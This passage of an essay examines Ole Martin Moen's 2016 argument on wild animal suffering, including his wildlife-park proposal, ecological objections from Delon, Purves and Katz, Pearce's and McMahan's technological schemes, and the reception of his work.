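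Some people would object that nature is valuable in itself. Moen replies that the Earth has changed radically over 3.5 billion years, and it would be curious if it had only now reached the state we ought to preserve forever. If the value lies in nature's existence, or in its many species, the plan leaves it intact. Neither answer addresses Hettinger's view, because Hettinger values nature's independence from people, which the parks would greatly reduce. As for beauty, Moen points out that the oceans, mountains and most plants would remain, as would the animals, though only in the parks. He doubts that some loss of beauty could justify letting billions of animals suffer.

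### The animals left behind

Moen also considers the worry that removing so many animals would make ecosystems unstable. He replies that nature is more like a war zone than a harmonious system. Animals already die in enormous numbers, so instability would mostly change which ones die and when, and nearly all those alive today will be dead within two or three decades. He adds that the disappearance of wild rabbits can't hurt wild wolves if there are none left. Ecosystems existed for millions of years without the "higher" animals, and Moen sees no reason to think nature would collapse without them now.

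The point about wolves and rabbits works only if people remove both. If people drastically reduce wild populations without eliminating them, the remaining animals have to live through the upheaval. And although some ecosystems in the distant past did without mammals and birds, today's ecosystems developed with them.

A more serious difficulty is that Moen counts only mammals and birds. Many of them eat insects or fish, and grazing animals eat plants that could feed other creatures. If they disappeared, some smaller animals might multiply, though others, such as the fleas and ticks that live on mammals, would decline. Tomasik's rough estimates, quoted by Delon and Purves, include a lowest total of 160 billion birds and mammals, compared with about a trillion land reptiles, a trillion land amphibians and 10 trillion fish. If those last three groups together grew by only 1.3%, they would add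 about as many animals as the plan had removed, even without counting insects.

This doesn't show that total suffering would rise, since the numbers might fall instead, and a fish may suffer less than a mammal. The possibility that fish and insects suffer strengthens Moen's claim about how much suffering there is in the wild, but it also means that nobody can say whether the Noah's Ark Suggestion would help.

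### Can anyone predict the results?

Delon and Purves argue that this kind of ignorance affects all large-scale intervention. They criticize genetic proposals by Johannsen, McMahan and Pearce and don't mention Moen, but their argument applies to his plan too. They agree that we should reduce suffering in the wild if we can do so without risking ecological disaster, but argue that we can't be confident enough of avoiding one.

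Their case rests on resilience, which is how much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it shifts into a different state. Such shifts can be abrupt and hard to foresee, and some of the resulting states are much worse for animals than others. An ecosystem is more resilient when several species fill the same role, because others can take over if one declines. If people lower the birth rate of a species that predators depend on, the predators may starve, and the prey may fail to recover from an epidemic because it no longer produces as many young. Climate change makes prediction even harder, since the same ecosystem may be very different in 50 years.

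Delon and Purves conclude that large interventions are as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it. Many people also think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and for them even odds would not justify intervening. Delon and Purves do not object to small interventions, such as freeing a deer from a fence. For anything larger, they recommend starting with small experiments and adjusting as results come in, though they suspect that more research may not make the problem much easier.

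The argument may rule out too much. Delon and Purves admit that it also threatens conservation projects, such as moving pikas, small mountain mammals, northwards as the climate warms. They reply that other values, such as ecosystem health, may justify some of these projects, but this doesn't help someone concerned only with welfare. Graham (2025) suspects that people hold work on wild animals to a stricter standard than other causes. Graham looks at four ways of dealing with unknown side effects, including ignoring them and assigning each a precise probability, and argues that none of them makes wild animals a special case if applied consistently. The complaint about double standards is fair, but the effects of emptying a forest are still just as hard to foresee.

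Destroying habitat might have more predictable results. In *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2016) holds that most wild animals have more bad experiences than good ones, and concludes that we should generally encourage the loss of their habitat. In *Two Challenges to Johannsen on Habitat Destruction*, Fischer argues similarly, against Johannsen's cautious approach, that if most wild lives are bad on balance, the consequences of some interventions are relatively clear.

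Johannsen replies that ordinary habitat loss doesn't reliably reduce the number of fast-breeding animals, many of which adapt easily and sometimes become more common on disturbed land. Only destruction that greatly reduces plant growth and the total mass of living things, such as turning land into desert, reliably lowers their numbers. The Noah's Ark Suggestion would leave most of the plants, so whatever replaced the mammals and birds would still have plenty of food.

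Johannsen also objects on moral grounds that destroying habitat kills animals with good lives. He grants that preventing enough misery could in principle justify this, but only if there were no better way. He thinks a better way would be inherited "genetic painkillers" that make pain bother young animals less during their first weeks. Nobody has yet developed these for wild animals, although researchers have bred mice that suffer less from pain.

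Katz answers Delon and Purves in *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* that developed from a chapter of the thesis. Katz accepts that the risks are real but denies that uncertainty alone is a reason to do nothing, because unforeseen effects can be good as well as bad. We should be most careful about changes that nobody can reverse, such as extinctions or ruined soil. People who know more than we do may one day need those species and soils to build ecosystems in which animals live better. In the thesis, Katz expresses this as a formula, which in slightly shortened form is

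expected welfare = *W* − *λ* × *P*.

Here *W* is the expected benefit to animals, *λ* is the risk of irreversible ecological change, and *P* is the "irreversibility premium", the value of the future options that such a change would destroy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *P* is 1,000. A vaccination campaign with a benefit of 100 and a 1% risk scores 90. Eradicating a predator, with a benefit of 500 and an 80% risk, scores −300. Katz does reject eradicating most predators for the foreseeable future. Nobody can yet put real numbers into the formula, so decisions will have to rely on best guesses for now, as Katz admits.

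According to Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, a summary of the published article, Katz now also gives a lower score to any intervention that greatly disturbs an ecosystem, because such disturbances tend to favour animals that breed fast and die young. Katz prefers modest projects, such as vaccinating wild animals against the cruellest diseases, as people have already done with rabies. Another is getting rid of warble flies, which burrow under the skin of deer and seem to matter little to the rest of the ecosystem. Katz also suggests working in cities and trying riskier methods on islands or in fenced reserves.

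By this standard, emptying the wild of mammals and birds would be a very bad bet. The parks and frozen embryos would preserve the species, but not the food webs they came from. A single park, however, would be much like the fenced reserves that Katz recommends. Keepers could test whether they can reduce hunger, disease and early death there without taking too much freedom from the animals, while the populations outside stay as they are. We would learn much less about the effects of removing those populations, since, as Delon and Purves warn, results from an isolated place may not carry over to connected ones.

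## Future technology, and how effective altruists and suffering-focused writers received the paper

Moen calls future technologies "our only hope" for reducing wild animal suffering on a large scale, and the parks are only one example of how they might help. He therefore wants researchers to take up the subject now and developers of new technologies to consider their effects on wild animals. He doesn't expect this to happen by itself, because we feel little sympathy for these animals, didn't cause their suffering, and can easily disregard a problem whose large-scale solution lies far in the future.

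"Only hope" is a little too strong, since people have already vaccinated wild animals against rabies, and fertility control exists too. *Wild animal welfare*, a bibliography by Pablo Stafforini, includes a 2007 study by Lauber and colleagues of six American communities, where residents disagreed about whether to manage deer and feral cats by killing or fertility control.

The same bibliography summarizes a 2006 paper by Clarke and Ng about a kangaroo cull at an Australian army base. They found that in a standard model of competing species, a lower birth rate doesn't change the size at which a population settles, so welfare could be much higher with just as many animals. Suppose a pair has ten young and two survive to replace the parents. If the pair had only four and two still survived, early deaths would fall from eight to two. Real populations may not behave like the model, and nobody can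 yet give contraceptives to billions of voles and sparrows. Moen is probably right that large-scale help for most of the animals he counts must wait for new technology.

### Wild nature on other planets

New technology could also make things worse. Moen's example is terraforming, making another planet fit for life from Earth. He thinks people might easily create enormous amounts of suffering if they did this and left the new ecosystems unregulated. A planet with a tenth as many birds and mammals as he attributes to the Earth would have 70 billion, nearly three times his figure for livestock. Tomasik gave a similar warning in a 2015 article, also listed in *Wild animal welfare*, urging people to make sure their descendants think twice before spreading ecosystems to new places.

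This warning is easier to defend than most of Moen's paper. Anyone who stocked a planet with animals would share responsibility for what happened to them, so Palmer, who thinks duties to help arise from relationships and past actions, could accept it. So could someone who cares only about suffering that humans cause. Leaving a planet barren also doesn't require predicting how an ecosystem will respond to interference.

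But unlike the case for treating an injured animal, the warning depends on whether wild lives are bad on balance. If most of the new animals had good lives, a hedonist would have a reason to welcome them even though the planet would also contain a great deal of suffering.

### Turning carnivores into herbivores

Jeff McMahan suggested in 2010 that genetic engineering might one day turn carnivores into herbivores, and that this might be a good idea. Moen thinks scientists could plausibly change what an animal likes to eat. He thinks it would be much harder to make a former carnivore thrive on plants, and to stop its former prey from multiplying until their lives become very bad. He also objects that the plan would end only the suffering that predators cause, which he regards as a small part of the total.

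Moen still presumes that ending predation would reduce suffering overall, but his own account of early death gives a reason to doubt this. In a stable rabbit population, all but about two of each pair's young die early, whether or not foxes eat any of them. Without predation, more of these young would die of hunger and disease, which Moen thinks usually takes longer. The foxes would also be eating plants that the rabbits need. The plan could therefore increase suffering unless someone also reduced the number of births, and then much of the benefit would come from the lower birth rate.

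### Bliss instead of pain

Moen also describes a more radical proposal by the philosopher David Pearce, in which people would eventually use biotechnology and nanotechnology to alter wild animals' nervous systems so that the animals felt only "gradients of bliss", or different degrees of pleasure. A hare that stepped on a thorn would feel less blissful and would pull its foot away to feel better. In theory, animals could behave exactly as they do today without any pain.

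Moen objects that this technology is even further off than what McMahan's plan needs. He also finds the plan needlessly complicated. If people could ever manage nature in such detail, he asks, why would they keep animals acting as they do now, when there would be far simpler ways to eliminate suffering?

That is a good objection if eliminating suffering is the only aim. But Pearce's plan would also fill the wild with happy animals, and Moen, a hedonist, counts their happiness as good. So if both plans were feasible, he would have a strong reason to prefer Pearce's to one that removes most mammals and birds from the wild.

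Pearce has also worked on a smaller proposal, a "welfare state" for elephants. *Wild animal welfare* lists his 2015 case study of it, which includes an estimate of the cost of looking after the whole species in the wild. Elephants are large and have few young, so they are a much easier case than voles. Moen doesn't discuss this proposal.

Moen discusses one of Pearce's thought experiments, in which you could push a button that quickly and painlessly destroyed all sentient life. According to Moen, Pearce thinks that ending billions of happy lives could be worth it to end all suffering. Moen doesn't say whether he would push the button, but he admits that critics could call his wildlife parks a "partial button pushing".

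### Painkillers for farm animals

Moen later returned to the idea of relieving suffering by acting directly on the nervous system, this time in farmed animals. In *Palliative Farming* (2022), Moen and Devolder start from the care of dying patients. Doctors give these patients increasing doses of strong drugs and accept that they will become dependent, because they won't live long enough to go through withdrawal. Many factory-farmed animals also suffer badly and die soon. Chickens raised for meat, for example, typically live less than six weeks. Moen and Devolder suggest exploring whether farmers could give such animals opiates, anti-inflammatory painkillers, or benzodiazepines, which reduce anxiety.

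These drugs are cheap to produce. A standard human dose of morphine costs about 6.5 cents, and a dose of ibuprofen less than one cent. Moen and Devolder also cite an experiment in which chickens were offered feed with and without a painkiller, and learned to eat an amount of the drug that suited their condition.

An animal rights theorist might object that people should stop exploiting animals instead of drugging them. Moen and Devolder reply that making an existing rights violation less painful for its victims is not clearly a violation itself. They also consider the objection that the drugs would make factory farming seem acceptable and so prolong it. They think the practice will last for decades anyway, and that the need for such drugs would draw attention to how bad the farms are. They worry most about theft of the drugs and damage to the environment. They conclude that nobody knows whether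 the idea is feasible, and that this is a reason to investigate it.

Moen and Devolder's argument only partly applies to wild animals, which they don't discuss. Many young wild animals also have just days or weeks to live. But a farmer controls what the chickens eat and knows when they will die, while nobody can give wild nestlings steady doses or tell which two of ten will survive. Those two might grow up less alert to danger. Moen rejected bombing forests with aspirin for a similar reason.

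The farming paper also weakens one of Moen's earlier comparisons. In 2016 he pointed to farm animals' food, warmth and safety from predators to suggest that a typical wild life might be worse than a typical captive one. In 2022 he and Devolder discuss the same comforts as a possible defence of factory farming, but reply that it would be naive to assume animals there are normally treated well. They note that breeders have produced meat chickens that are constantly hungry and grow too fast for their legs to support them. Most livestock are chickens, so their condition affects what a typical captive life is like. It doesn't affect Moen's argument from the number of wild animals.

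### Pessimism and human survival

Wild animals appear in a 2021 article that won Moen the University of Oslo's Zapffe Prize. The article is about the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe (1899–1990), who thought that the human intellect burdens us with awareness of suffering, death and our own insignificance. He concluded that life is too painful to justify having children.

Moen argues that someone who shares this bleak view should instead support biomedical enhancement, the use of biotechnology to improve people's abilities or well-being beyond what is needed to treat disease. The worse life is now, he reasons, the stronger the case for changing it. The risk that enhancement might wipe out humanity should not deter a follower of Zapffe, since Zapffe thought extinction better than life as it is. If enhancement made life good enough, Zapffe's argument against having children would no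 longer work.

Moen considers the objection that even happy people would have to ignore the suffering in nature. He answers with Pearce's long-term hope of redesigning ecosystems and rewriting the genomes of vertebrates, and says that a follower of Zapffe who is distressed by animal suffering should endorse it. Such a person also shouldn't want humanity to die out, because human extinction would not reduce suffering in the wild and might well lead to more wild animals.

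This is friendlier to Pearce than the 2016 paper was, though it is a claim about what follows from Zapffe's views and may not be Moen's own position. Moen says there would be "everything to win, and nothing to lose" in aiming to enhance animal welfare. But a failed attempt could leave animals alive and in more pain than before. Human survival also helps wild animals only if people choose to help them, and people might instead spread wild nature to other planets, as Moen had warned.

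### Does Moen give priority to suffering?

Pearce's button helps show how Moen's view relates to suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness. Suppose the future contains 100 units of suffering and 120 of pleasure. Someone who weighs the two equally has a reason not to push the button, but someone who counts suffering double compares 200 with 120 and has a reason to push it.

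In *An Argument for Hedonism*, Moen counts pleasure as well as pain, and explains other supposed values by their effects on the two. This doesn't give suffering priority, though a hedonist could add that pain weighs more. In his doctoral thesis, *Because it feels good* (2012), Moen also argues that evolution explains the function of pleasure and pain without removing the value of the feelings themselves. An animal's pain can therefore help it survive and still be bad.

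The wild animal paper has much in common with suffering-focused writing. It draws on Tomasik and Pearce, and it is almost entirely about pain. But Moen assumes only that suffering is bad, and he also gives weight to good lives. He treats preventing such lives through sterilization as a loss, though a "much smaller loss" than killing.

In his case against having children, David Benatar holds that the suffering in a possible life counts against creating it, while the happiness in it doesn't count in favour. This principle would let Moen go further, by counting the pain that sterilization prevents and ignoring the lost pleasure. Moen explains the principle in his article on Zapffe but doesn't adopt it. His 2016 paper is compatible with suffering-focused ethics but doesn't require readers to accept it.

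### The paper's reception and later work

*Wild animal welfare* lists Moen's paper and reprints its abstract without comment. In 2017 Moen discussed the subject with the philosopher Morten Tønnessen at På Kanten, a Norwegian philosophy festival. OsloMet lists the conversation as "Ville dyrs lidelser" ("The sufferings of wild animals"). Neither this conversation nor the paper's listing in *Wild animal welfare* shows that other researchers took up his argument.

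At least two later works on the same questions did not credit Moen for points he had made. Delon and Purves criticized McMahan's and Pearce's plans in 2018 without mentioning Moen, who had already raised some of the difficulties. Katz's thesis credits Faria with a point that Moen had also made. Two cases are too few to show how the field as a whole responded.

Moen also understates how much others had written about wild animal suffering. He wrote that animal ethicists had neglected wild animals "with very few exceptions", most notably Pearce and McMahan. Yet *Wild animal welfare* lists more than a dozen pieces from the 2015 volume of the journal *Relations* alone, including Palmer's article and a reply to it by Faria. Of these, Moen cites only Tomasik's, in an online version. Readers who knew this literature would have found much of his argument familiar.

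Later in 2016, Sittler-Adamczewski drew a bolder conclusion in *Consistent vegetarianism and the suffering of wild animals*, which appears in the same bibliography. Some vegetarians believe that farmed animals' lives are worse than not existing. Sittler-Adamczewski argues that wild animals' lives are worse still, so these vegetarians should make reducing the number of wild animals a top priority. Moen's case for research doesn't depend on any such claim.

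Moen says little about what the research should involve. Ng was more specific in 1995, when he proposed "welfare biology", a science that would study which species can have good or bad lives, how well they fare, and how to improve their welfare. Ng also thought that reducing animal suffering in the long term depends on scientific advances, and he concluded that strict limits on animal experiments might be bad for animals overall. Moen's hopes for technology raise the same problem, but he doesn't address it.

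Recent work is more practical than Moen's paper. Some of it comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort and money do the most good. Graham, for example, wrote for effective altruists about unknown side effects. Vets and ecologists could already begin on the vaccines and parasite control that Katz recommends. But a vaccine against one disease may do little about hunger or the early deaths of most young animals, which Moen thinks we need new technology to address.
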